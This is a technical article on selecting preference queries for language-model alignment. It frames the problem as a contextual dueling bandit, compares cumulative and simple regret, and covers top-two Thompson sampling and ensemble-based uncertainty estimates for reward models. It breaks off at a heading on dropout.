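# Choosing preference queries for language model alignment: exploration and pure exploration

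## Preference collection as a dueling bandit

Preference-based alignment trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers rely on these judgements because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls preference data a proxy signal for a reward that researchers cannot state precisely. A *preference query* is one prompt with two responses, sent to a rater who picks the better one. A project's *query budget* is the number of queries it can pay raters to answer.

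Researchers treat the choice of queries within that budget as a *bandit problem*, in which a learner repeatedly picks from a set of options, observes only the result of the option it picked, and bases the next pick on what it has observed so far. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose payouts a gambler can discover only by playing.

The choice of queries matters because labels are scarce. Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches to train the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), but most research groups have far smaller budgets. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* that labels are especially expensive in areas such as health and science, where experts have to give the feedback.

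### From labels to an aligned model

The usual reference point for the whole procedure is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict the next word of a text. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers. This supervised stage produces the first *policy*, meaning the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

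Imitation needs people who can write an ideal answer, and often no single ideal answer exists. Comparing two candidates is much easier, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so the next stage collects comparisons. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, over a set of 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but the pairs overlap heavily, so the number of labels is a poor measure of how much information they contain. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as separate data points, their model overfitted after a single pass through the data, and they had to process all the pairs from one prompt as a unit.

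Labels are also noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To learn from answers that vary, researchers need a rule linking the quality of two responses to the chance that a rater picks one over the other, and nearly all of them use the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $r(x, y)$ and sets

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

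The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. If the two responses have rewards 2.0 and 1.5, the difference is 0.5, and $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$ is about 0.62, so a rater prefers the first response about 62% of the time. Rewards of 10.0 and 9.5 give the same probability, so we can learn differences in reward from comparisons, but not its absolute level.

The hidden rewards have to be estimated, and this is the job of the *reward model*. Engineers usually build it from the supervised policy, replacing the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a single score. Writing $y_w$ for the response that won a comparison and $y_l$ for the one that lost, they choose the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to minimise

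$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the labelled data. With scores of 2.0 and 1.5, the loss is about 0.47 if the rater picks the first response and 0.97 if the rater picks the second. The surprising label moves the scores further.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability toward the responses that score well. The standard objective is

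$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference, normally the supervised policy. The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is computed by sampling many responses from $\pi$ and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it is penalised. The reward model was trained on responses like those the reference policy writes, and its scores are little better than guesses on responses far from these. Without the penalty, the optimiser would find text that the reward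 model mistakenly scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

The sequence of fitting a reward model and then optimising against it goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Their starting point is a known result about the KL-penalised objective, whose best policy has the form

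$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is out of the question. But the equation also runs backwards, expressing the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

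The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the policy, with parameters $\theta$, and the reference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

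The term $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the *implicit reward*. A policy trained this way also serves as a scoring function. A response has a positive implicit reward if training has made it more likely than under the reference. The scale depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward gap of 0.5 from the earlier example requires the odds of the first response over the second to rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148.

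It is unsettled whether a separate reward model is worth training when labels are few. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model as labels came in, both with and without a reward model. The version without one beat training on a fixed dataset but fell well short of the version with one. This result comes from a single team at Google DeepMind tuning its own algorithms. The two approaches can also be combined. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) train the policy with DPO or a similar loss and keep a reward model to help choose what to compare.

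### The contextual dueling bandit

In an ordinary bandit problem, each pick returns a number, such as a payout. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) covers cases where no such number is available. For example, people find it hard to rate the taste of a dish on an absolute scale but can say that A tastes better than B. A more practical example is a search engine, which can interleave the results of two ranking methods on one page and learn from the clicks which method the user prefers. In each round, the learner picks two of $K$ options to duel and sees only which one wins. The paper gives the Bradley-Terry model as one of two examples of how the winning probabilities might arise.

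The best search ranking depends on who is searching and for what. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) therefore gives the learner some information, the *context*, before it chooses. Each round has a context and a hidden table of winning probabilities. The learner chooses two actions and observes which one wins. The aim is now to find a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each context.

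Dudík and colleagues also questioned whether a best action always exists. Suppose one user ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each user is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no option beats both of the others. They therefore proposed the *von Neumann winner*, a randomised policy that wins at least half of its duels, on average, against any other policy, and showed that one always exists. Alignment research mostly avoids this complication by assuming the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has one reward. Cycles are then impossible, and the von Neumann winner is the policy with the highest average reward.

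Liu, Chen and colleagues set out how the pieces correspond when the learner is aligning a language model:

| Contextual dueling bandit | Language model alignment |
|---|---|
| Context | Prompt |
| Action | Response |
| Duel | Preference query |
| Environment | Rater |
| Outcome of the duel | Preference label |
| Past rounds | Preference dataset collected so far |

In the bandit literature, "policy" covers the learner's whole procedure, including any reward model it consults. Language model researchers use the word for the language model alone, as we do here.

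A round in the experiments of Asghari and colleagues shows the loop at work. A prompt arrives; one of theirs asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative in sentiment. The current policy writes sixteen responses, which make 120 possible pairs, and the learner selects one pair. The rater then chooses. In these experiments the rater was itself a model, built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback: it computed a reward for each response, converted the two rewards into a Bradley-Terry probability, and drew the winner at random with that probability. The learner adds the prompt, the winner and the loser to its dataset and adjusts the reward model and the policy before moving on. (In practice it handles 64 prompts at a time before adjusting anything.)

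In the problem Yue and colleagues studied, the learner had a short list of options and could compare the same two hundreds of times, counting wins. Counting wins is useless for language models, because a model can produce a practically unlimited number of responses and most prompts come up once. A label helps only to the extent that the reward model or the policy generalises from it to other prompts and responses, and this shapes all the methods built for language models.

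Ouyang and colleagues also use the term "bandit", but for their reinforcement learning stage, because the policy receives a prompt, gives one response and gets one reward. The reward model supplies the feedback in that stage, as often as the computing budget allows. The dueling bandit describes the outer loop, in which a rater compares responses and each comparison uses up part of the query budget.

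### What the learner can choose

In the original contextual problem, the context is random. A laboratory with a stock of prompts can choose among them, so Mehta and colleagues study an "active" version in which the learner selects the prompt as well as the two responses. They judge the resulting policy by how it does on its worst prompt, a demanding standard that makes the choice of prompts matter more.

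The simplest way to choose responses is *passive sampling*, which means drawing two from the policy and sending them to the rater without considering how informative the comparison would be. This is easy to implement but wastes labels. For the prompt about drinking water, two of the sixteen responses were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A rater comparing these can express at most a preference about wording. Another of the sixteen was "Neutral.", and comparing it with "Positive." lets the rater express a preference about the substance of the answer. *Active selection* means looking for these more informative pairs, generally by estimating where the reward model is uncertain.

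The learner can also decline to ask when a query would provide too little information. The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun gives a formula for this information when the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response. The formula multiplies $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins, by a factor that grows with the distance between the features of the two responses. At $p = 0.62$, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.24, and at $p = 0.99$ it is about 0.01, so a comparison with a nearly certain outcome provides perhaps a twenty-fourth as much information, other things equal. For the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", each response may well be equally likely to win, which maximizes $p(1-p)$, but the responses differ so little that the label carries almost no information. Where raters differ in reliability, the learner may also choose the rater.

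All these choices depend on whether the learner must give good responses throughout, because users are reading them, or only has to produce a good policy at the end.

### Offline, periodic and online collection

The remaining decision is how often to update the model while the labels come in. Asghari and colleagues define three options. In *offline* collection, the initial policy writes every response, and training starts only after the raters have labeled them all. In *periodic* collection, the raters label a large batch, the researchers train a new reward model and a new policy on all the data gathered so far, and the new policy writes the responses for the next batch. In *online* collection, the researchers adjust the reward model and the policy slightly after every small batch. Their periodic version updated the policy after 25,600 labels, and their online version updated it after 64.

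Most implementations are still offline, according to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025). InstructGPT was nearly offline, since most of its comparisons were between responses from supervised policies. The Llama models collected preferences periodically. Llama 2 used weekly batches, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds with fresh preference annotations in each. For Llama 3, the two responses to a prompt came from different models trained on different data mixes, which is a way to get varied pairs without estimating how informative any particular pair would be.

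Offline collection is weak for the same reason that training needs a KL penalty. As the policy improves, it writes responses unlike those in the dataset, and the reward model has no labels for such responses to correct its errors. Labeling fresh responses from the current policy supplies them, but the pairs become harder to judge. Over successive batches of Llama 2 annotation, the share of pairs that annotators marked as negligibly different or could not decide between rose sharply, because both responses were now good. A passive learner thus tends to meet more near-ties as it improves, which is one reason to expect selection to matter more late in training than early.

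Frequent updates also have drawbacks. Periodic collection trains new models from scratch in every period, so halving the period doubles the number of training runs. Small online adjustments avoid this retraining but can be unstable. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. They prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for each response.

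How often a method updates is separate from how it picks its pairs. The online baseline of Asghari and colleagues was passive; it generated sixteen responses to each prompt and sent the rater two at random. Their full method ran the same loop but used uncertainty estimates to choose the pair. Mehta and colleagues offer an offline, active variant, which selects from existing preference data. When a paper compares an active online method with a passive offline one, the gap in their results reflects both changes.

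## Two goals for the same queries

We can judge a learner that chooses its own preference queries by the responses it shows while learning or by the policy it ends up with. These two standards often favour different queries. Bandit researchers measure both as *regret*, which is how much less reward the learner obtained than it could have if it had known the rater's preferences from the start.

### Cumulative regret

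A preference query shows two responses, so its regret has to account for both. Liu and colleagues take the average. If $y_t^*$ is the best response to the prompt $x_t$, and the learner shows $y_t$ and $y_t'$, the regret of query $t$ is

$$R_t = r(x_t, y_t^*) - \frac{r(x_t, y_t) + r(x_t, y_t')}{2}.$$

Suppose the best response has a reward of 2.0 and the learner compares two responses with rewards of 1.5 and 0.5. Their average reward is 1.0, so the regret $R_t$ is $2.0 - 1.0 = 1.0$. *Cumulative regret* is the sum of $R_t$ over all $T$ queries.

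To keep this sum low, the learner has to try responses it is unsure about, since one of them may be better than any it has found (exploration). But each poor response adds to the sum, so the learner also has to use the good responses it already knows (exploitation). This goal is therefore called *exploration and exploitation*.

Balancing the two goals is harder with comparisons than in an ordinary bandit. A gambler who plays the best machine has zero regret and still observes its payout again. A preference query has zero regret only if both responses are as good as the best one. If only one such response exists, the learner has to compare it with itself, and the label is uninformative. The conflict eases when a prompt has several good answers that differ in substance, because comparing two of them is informative and adds little regret.

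### Simple regret and best-arm identification

Under *pure exploration*, only the final policy matters. Its shortfall is the *simple regret*,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy the learner returns, $\pi^*$ is the best policy, and $J$ averages the reward over prompts and over the responses the policy writes. The responses shown during learning do not appear in the formula.

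The idea comes from *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008), which contrasts two kinds of product test. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the participants need a cure themselves, so every wrong treatment matters. A cosmetics company that tests several formulas for a cream cares only about the quality of the one it ends up selling. Testing a bad formula costs the company the same as testing a good one.

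*Best-arm identification* is a stricter form of pure exploration. The learner must name the option, or "arm", with the highest expected reward, and it either succeeds or fails. Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, distinguish two versions. With a *fixed budget*, the learner has a set number of trials and tries to minimize the probability of naming the wrong arm. With *fixed confidence*, it must keep that probability below a chosen level $\delta$, say 0.05, and tries to stop as early as possible. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback*, apply the fixed-confidence version to learners that can ask for comparisons as well as ratings. They call a strategy $\delta$-correct if it stops with probability one and names the wrong arm with probability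 at most $\delta$. Paid annotation is usually closer to the fixed-budget version, because the developer buys a set number of labels.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected simple regret is never larger than the probability of naming the wrong arm. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) credits this relation to earlier work by Audibert and Bubeck. The regret can be much smaller than the probability. For example, if two arms have average rewards of 0.90 and 0.89 and a learner names the wrong one half the time, the probability of error is 0.5 but the expected simple regret is 0.005.

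Near-ties also dominate the cost of finding the best arm. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey, describes a fixed-budget method called Successive Rejects, which works in phases and drops the arm with the lowest average after each one. With $K$ arms and $n$ trials, its simple regret is of order

$$\exp\left(-\frac{c\,n}{H \ln K}\right), \qquad H = \sum_{i \neq i^*} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2},$$

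where $c$ is a constant, $i^*$ is the best arm and $\Delta_i$ is the gap between arm $i$ and the best arm. An arm with a gap of 0.1 adds 100 to $H$, and one with a gap of 0.01 adds 10,000. A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways that raters like almost equally, so naming the single best response would use up labels on distinctions that hardly affect anyone. Simple regret is the more sensible measure here.

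### What the final policy has to get right

Finding a policy that is good on average is less demanding than finding the best response to every prompt or estimating the reward of every response accurately. Even people who care only about the end result can easily confuse the first goal with the other two.

Finding the best response to every prompt means solving a separate bandit problem for each one. Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li (2026), in *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*, note that the number of samples then grows in proportion to the number of contexts, which can be huge. They instead let the learner choose the most informative contexts during learning, and aim to minimize the policy's simple regret averaged over the contexts it will meet in deployment. A weakness on a rare prompt adds little to this average, but it can matter much more if the developer judges the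 policy by its worst prompt, as Mehta and colleagues do.

Learning an accurate reward model is yet another goal, because a good policy requires only identifying which responses are good. Suppose three responses to a prompt have true rewards of 2.0, 1.9 and −3.0. A reward model that scores them 1.94, 1.96 and −3.0 is almost perfect by the usual measure, with a mean squared error of 0.0024, but a policy that follows it picks the second-best response and loses 0.1 in reward. A model that scores them 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0 has a mean squared error of 1.33, yet a policy that follows it picks the best response. Brunskill and colleagues make the same point mathematically. Regression methods rely on a loss that changes smoothly with the estimates, whereas a policy's loss jumps when two estimates swap order.

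So a learner that sends raters whatever the reward model is least sure about may spend many labels on responses that no sensible policy would give. Errors on bad responses are not always harmless, though, since reinforcement learning can exploit a score that is too high. A label on a bad response is useful to the extent that it prevents this. (The KL penalty complicates all of this, since the policy that training aims for is then no longer the one with the highest reward, and some of the theory measures regret against the penalised objective instead.)

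### Low cumulative regret limits the final choice

To some extent, a learner with low cumulative regret also ends up with a good policy. If a learner in an ordinary bandit finally recommends an arm drawn at random from its past pulls, its expected simple regret equals its average regret per pull. A cumulative regret of 250 after 1,000 pulls therefore guarantees an expected simple regret of at most 0.25.

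But Bubeck and colleagues proved that low cumulative regret also prevents the simple regret from falling too fast. Their theorem concerns arms that pay either 0 or 1. Suppose a learner guarantees that, whatever the arms' payoff probabilities, its expected cumulative regret after $n$ pulls is at most a constant times some function $\varepsilon(n)$. Now take any three or more arms whose payoff probabilities are all different and all below 1. For at least one ordering of these arms, the expected simple regret satisfies

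$$\mathbb{E}[r_n] \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best arm and the next best, and $D$ is a constant that does not depend on $n$. The condition about ordering is there because a learner that always pulls the third arm has no regret at all if the third arm happens to be the best.

This floor rises as the guaranteed cumulative regret falls. In the best algorithms for exploration and exploitation, cumulative regret grows like $\ln n$, so the floor is proportional to $n^{-D}$, and ten times as many pulls lower it only by a fixed factor. If the learner pulls all arms equally often, its cumulative regret grows in proportion to $n$, but its simple regret can fall exponentially.

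The proof relies on the chance that the best arm does badly at first. If the best arm gives a reward half the time, the chance that its first ten pulls all give no reward is 1 in 1,024. To keep cumulative regret low, a learner must soon stop pulling an arm that looks this bad, so it may never find out that the arm is the best. A learner that pulls all arms equally will keep pulling it, and the chance of 100 failures in a row is below 1 in $10^{30}$. The full proof also assumes that the worst arm has given no reward, so the learner cannot tell the best arm from the worst.

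It would be a mistake to conclude that a pure-exploration learner should sample everything equally. For equal sampling, Bubeck and colleagues give the bound

$$\mathbb{E}[r_n] \;\le\; \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0} \Delta_i\, e^{-\Delta_i^2 \lfloor n/K \rfloor}.$$

With 20 arms, one of them better than all the others by 0.1, the bound after 1,000 pulls is about 1.15, which is useless because the shortfall cannot exceed 0.1. After 20,000 pulls the bound is below 0.0001. The bound shrinks exponentially, but this helps only once each arm has had many pulls.

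At moderate budgets, a method built for low cumulative regret can return a better arm. Bubeck and colleagues tested one called UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), which pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{T_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average payoff of arm $i$ so far, $T_i$ is the number of times the learner has pulled it, $t$ is the current round and $\alpha$ sets the amount of exploration. UCB soon concentrates on the promising arms, while equal sampling keeps spending most of its pulls on hopeless ones. In simulations with 20 arms, UCB had the advantage at moderate budgets. The budgets at which equal sampling overtakes it lay beyond the range of the plots, where simple regret is often too small for a computer to represent. Bubeck and colleagues therefore say that one should read their theorem as a result about the limit of very many pulls.

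Preference collection never gets near that limit, because few pairs come up twice. The theorem also requires a guarantee that holds for unrelated arms, whereas a reward model generalises, so labels on similar responses can correct an unlucky start. The theorem is still a good reason not to treat low cumulative regret as evidence of the best possible final policy, but it doesn't predict how much worse the final policy will be after, say, 10,000 labels. It also doesn't rule out optimistic rules like UCB for pure exploration, and some of the methods for choosing prompts use one.

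Zhong and colleagues proved that, with a fixed budget, no algorithm can be optimal for both goals. They note that any algorithm whose cumulative regret grows as slowly as possible misidentifies the best arm with a probability of at least order $1/T$ after $T$ trials, whereas specialised methods make this probability exponentially small. Their algorithm resembles UCB, with a parameter that can enlarge the bonus for rarely tried arms to suit best-arm identification or shrink it to suit low cumulative regret.

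### Thompson sampling and top-two sampling

*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, is among the most popular methods for keeping cumulative regret low. The learner maintains a posterior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible set of rewards given the data so far. In each round, it draws one set of rewards from this distribution and plays the arm with the highest reward in that draw. The chance of playing an arm therefore equals the posterior probability that it is the best.

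Russo (2016), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, explains why Thompson sampling is slow to become certain. Once the posterior probability that a particular arm is best reaches 0.95, Thompson sampling plays the other arms only about once in 20 rounds, even though the remaining doubt is about those arms. It plays them even less often as certainty grows, so the posterior probability that one of them is best falls only polynomially. This behaviour suits a service whose users see every response, because they rarely see an option that is probably inferior.

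Russo's remedy, *top-two Thompson sampling*, adds one step. The learner draws a set of rewards as before and calls the best arm in that draw the leader. With probability $\beta$, often one half, it plays the leader. Otherwise it keeps drawing new sets of rewards until a different arm is best, and it plays that arm, the challenger. The extra draws take computing time but require no additional labels. In the long run, a share $\beta$ of the measurements goes to the best arm and the rest go to its rivals, mostly those hardest to distinguish from it. The posterior probability of error now falls exponentially. With $\beta = 1/2$, the exponent is at least half that of the best possible rule for any set of arms.

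Russo tested this on five arms that paid off with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Thompson sampling reached low levels of confidence as quickly as the top-two version, but it needed over 60% more measurements to reach a confidence of 0.95 and over 250% more to reach 0.99. The repair therefore matters most to someone who wants near-certainty, and less to a developer who would accept any of several good policies. *Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues, 2022) later extended the fixed-confidence guarantees for top-two methods from Gaussian payoffs with known variance to bounded payoffs in general. It also showed that the leader can simply be the arm with the best average so far.

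Changing the parameter $\beta$ moves the method between the two goals, and at $\beta = 1$ it is ordinary Thompson sampling. Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, analysed a model that counts losses both during an experiment and after it, when the experimenter gives the whole population one option. They found that these losses affect the best share of measurements for the leading arm, but not the best way to divide the rest among its rivals. In a simulation with six arms and a population of 100 million, lowering $\beta$ from near 1 greatly shortened the experiment and barely changed the total regret. Ruling out each rival takes a similar number of measurements either way, and a lower $\beta$ means they are made earlier.

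Both papers study arms that return a number. A preference query compares two options, so it can include both the leader and the challenger. Several selection rules for language models differ mainly in how they choose the challenger.

### Live users and paid raters

Liu and colleagues match the two goals to two ways of collecting preferences. A chat service such as ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Both responses should be good because the user came for help, so the goal is to balance exploration and exploitation. A developer who pays annotators wants a well-aligned model from as few labels as possible. The responses can be poor as long as the labels are useful, so the goal is best-arm identification, in the loose sense of finding the best policy. Liu and colleagues assume that low-quality responses are safe to show to hired annotators.

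That assumption is too simple, because alignment work includes prompts about violence, abuse and self-harm, and annotators have to read whatever the learner selects. A learner that selects queries only for their information ignores the effect on annotators. The cosmetics company in Bubeck and colleagues' example would also want to know if one of its creams burned the testers. Zhong and colleagues describe a company with ten candidate vaccines and a budget of 1,000 tests that wants to find the best vaccine and also protect the participants.

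However, minimising cumulative regret would be a clumsy way to protect annotators. A hundred slightly dull answers can add up to as much regret as one very disturbing answer, even though the dull ones hurt nobody. A developer could instead remove harmful candidates before the selection step and let the learner explore freely among the rest. The goal would still be pure exploration, but over a restricted set of candidates.

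The other half of the mapping also needs qualifying, because a service may collect comparisons briefly and then deploy the result for much longer. Qin and Russo observe that companies often run a bandit algorithm until they have enough data to choose a single option for everyone. Cumulative regret over the trial alone leaves out most of the people affected, who receive that option after the trial ends.

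A service that never stops collecting comparisons may still ask for them in only, say, one conversation out of 100. In the other 99, users get a single response from the current policy, so their loss depends on that policy's simple regret. The service then has a strong reason to choose informative comparisons, even though its raters are its own users. The choice between the goals depends on how many people see the responses in the queries, how many see responses from the resulting policies, and how much a bad response harms each group.

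### When exploration pays for itself

An invented example shows how this calculation works. A developer has 1,000 queries and can choose between a cautious rule and an exploratory rule.

| | Cautious rule | Exploratory rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative regret after 1,000 queries | 250 | 1,500 |
| Average regret per query | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Simple regret of the final policy | 0.10 | 0.02 |

If only the queries count, the cautious rule is six times better. If only the final policy counts, the exploratory rule is five times better. Now suppose that the developer freezes the final policy and serves $N$ responses with it, and that regret matters equally whenever it occurs. The total is $250 + 0.10N$ for the cautious rule and $1{,}500 + 0.02N$ for the exploratory one. These are equal when

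$$N = \frac{1{,}500 - 250}{0.10 - 0.02} = 15{,}625.$$

With more than 15,625 responses, the exploratory rule has the lower total. A popular service would pass this number almost immediately, while an internal tool for a small team might never reach it.

The break-even point depends on how we count regret. Regret per query is an average over two responses, so counting each response separately doubles the regret from the queries and moves the break-even point to 31,250 responses. A developer who gives paid annotators' regret a tenth of the weight of users' regret breaks even after about 1,560 responses. If the developer gives annotators' regret no weight, the exploratory rule is preferable from the start.

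The break-even point depends even more on the difference between the final policies. If the exploratory rule ended with a simple regret of 0.09 instead of 0.02, the break-even point would be 125,000. Developers rarely know this difference in advance, and it is hard to measure afterwards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward advantage of 0.08 means winning about 52% of comparisons, and estimating a win rate to within two percentage points takes roughly 2,400 comparisons, more than twice the query budget in the example.

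## Estimating what the reward model does not yet know

Under either goal, the learner has to predict which labels would change its reward model, and a single score per response is not enough for this. Suppose the reward model scores two responses equally, so that each has a 50% chance of winning. The learner can't tell from these scores whether raters are split between the two responses or it has too few labels to know which is better.

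We can distinguish the two cases by considering all the reward models that fit the existing labels about equally well. Take two polite refusals that differ by a few words. Every plausible reward model may give the first a 50% chance of winning. Now take a short answer and a detailed answer on a topic with no labels yet. Half of the plausible models may give the short answer an 88% chance (a reward advantage of 2) and the other half 12%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but only the second pair is likely to yield a useful label. If the short answer wins, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the models that favour it from 50% to 88%, and the predicted chance that the next rater also picks it rises from 50% to about 79%. A label on the refusals leaves the prediction for that pair at 50%.

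Doubt that more labels would remove is *epistemic uncertainty*. The rest is rater uncertainty, which the technical literature calls aleatoric. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of estimation methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, gives the standard way to separate them. Let $Y$ be 1 if the first response wins and 0 otherwise, and let $p_\theta$ be its chance of winning under the plausible reward model $\theta$. Then

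$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(p_\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{rater}}.$$

The total is 0.25 for both pairs. For the refusals, all of it is rater uncertainty. For the other pair, 0.144 is epistemic and 0.106 is rater uncertainty. To compute the epistemic part, the learner needs a collection of plausible reward models or a substitute for the collection.

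### Ensembles of small heads

The usual approach is to train several reward models on the same labels and measure how much they disagree. Training ten complete language models would take a lot of computation, so in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had ten reward models share most of it. They passed each prompt and response through Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, and took its last-layer *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text. Ten small networks, called heads, each turned this embedding into a score. The researchers trained only the heads on the labels.

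Ten heads trained on the same labels could easily end up almost identical. To prevent this, Dwaracherla and colleagues started each head from different random weights and penalised it for moving away from them. With $\theta$ for the weights of all $K$ heads, $\tilde\theta$ for their initial values and $\mathcal{L}_k$ for the preference loss of head $k$, the training objective is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_k(\theta) + \lambda\,\|\theta-\tilde\theta\|_2.$$

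On responses like those in the labeled data, the preference loss outweighs the penalty, and the heads learn to give similar scores. On unfamiliar responses, nothing makes their scores converge, so the scores still reflect the heads' random starting points. The researchers reduced $\lambda$ as labels accumulated. They also tried different numbers of heads and found little improvement beyond ten.

Heads can disagree about scores while agreeing about preferences, because comparisons don't fix the absolute level of the rewards. If one head scores every response 8 points higher than another does, the two predict the same preferences, yet the standard deviation of each response's score is about 5.7. *RewardUQ* adds a second penalty that keeps scores near zero. Dwaracherla and colleagues instead measured the spread of the preference probability, which doesn't change when a head's scores all shift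 by the same amount.

The spread of the preference probability is also the better measure for near-duplicates. Heads may give very different rewards to the answer "Positive.", but each head will give "Positive sentiment." almost the same reward as "Positive.", so they all predict a preference probability of about 50%. The intervals in *RewardUQ* are too wide for such pairs because they combine the highest plausible reward of one response with the lowest plausible reward of the other. If each reward is uncertain by 2 in either direction, the interval for two equally good near-duplicates runs from about 2% to 98%.

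### Epistemic neural networks

An *epistemic neural network* has an additional input $z$, the epistemic index, drawn at random from a fixed distribution (*Epistemic Neural Networks*, 2021). For a reward model, each value of $z$ gives one plausible reward function. An ordinary ensemble is a special case in which $z$ picks one of the members with equal probability, as *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) points out. A rule for selecting queries only has to draw values of $z$, so engineers can change the network without changing the rule.

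Asghari and colleagues let $z$ run from 0 to 100. At $z = 0$ the network uses an ordinary head, which supplies the rewards for training the policy. Each of the other hundred values selects two small networks whose outputs are summed: a *prior network*, whose random weights never change, and a *differential network*, which is trained on the labels. Suppose a prior network scores one response 1.3 above another, but the labels imply a gap of 0.4. Its differential network then learns to add −0.9 to the gap. For responses unlike any in the labeled data, the differential network has learned no such correction, so the hundred sums remain spread out. Because the prior networks stay fixed, further training does not remove this source of variety.

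The two hundred extra networks add less than 5% to the model's nine billion parameters. In this design, the labels train the transformer only through the ordinary head. The differential networks learn with the transformer held fixed, so the researchers don't have to train it a hundred times.

### Dropout

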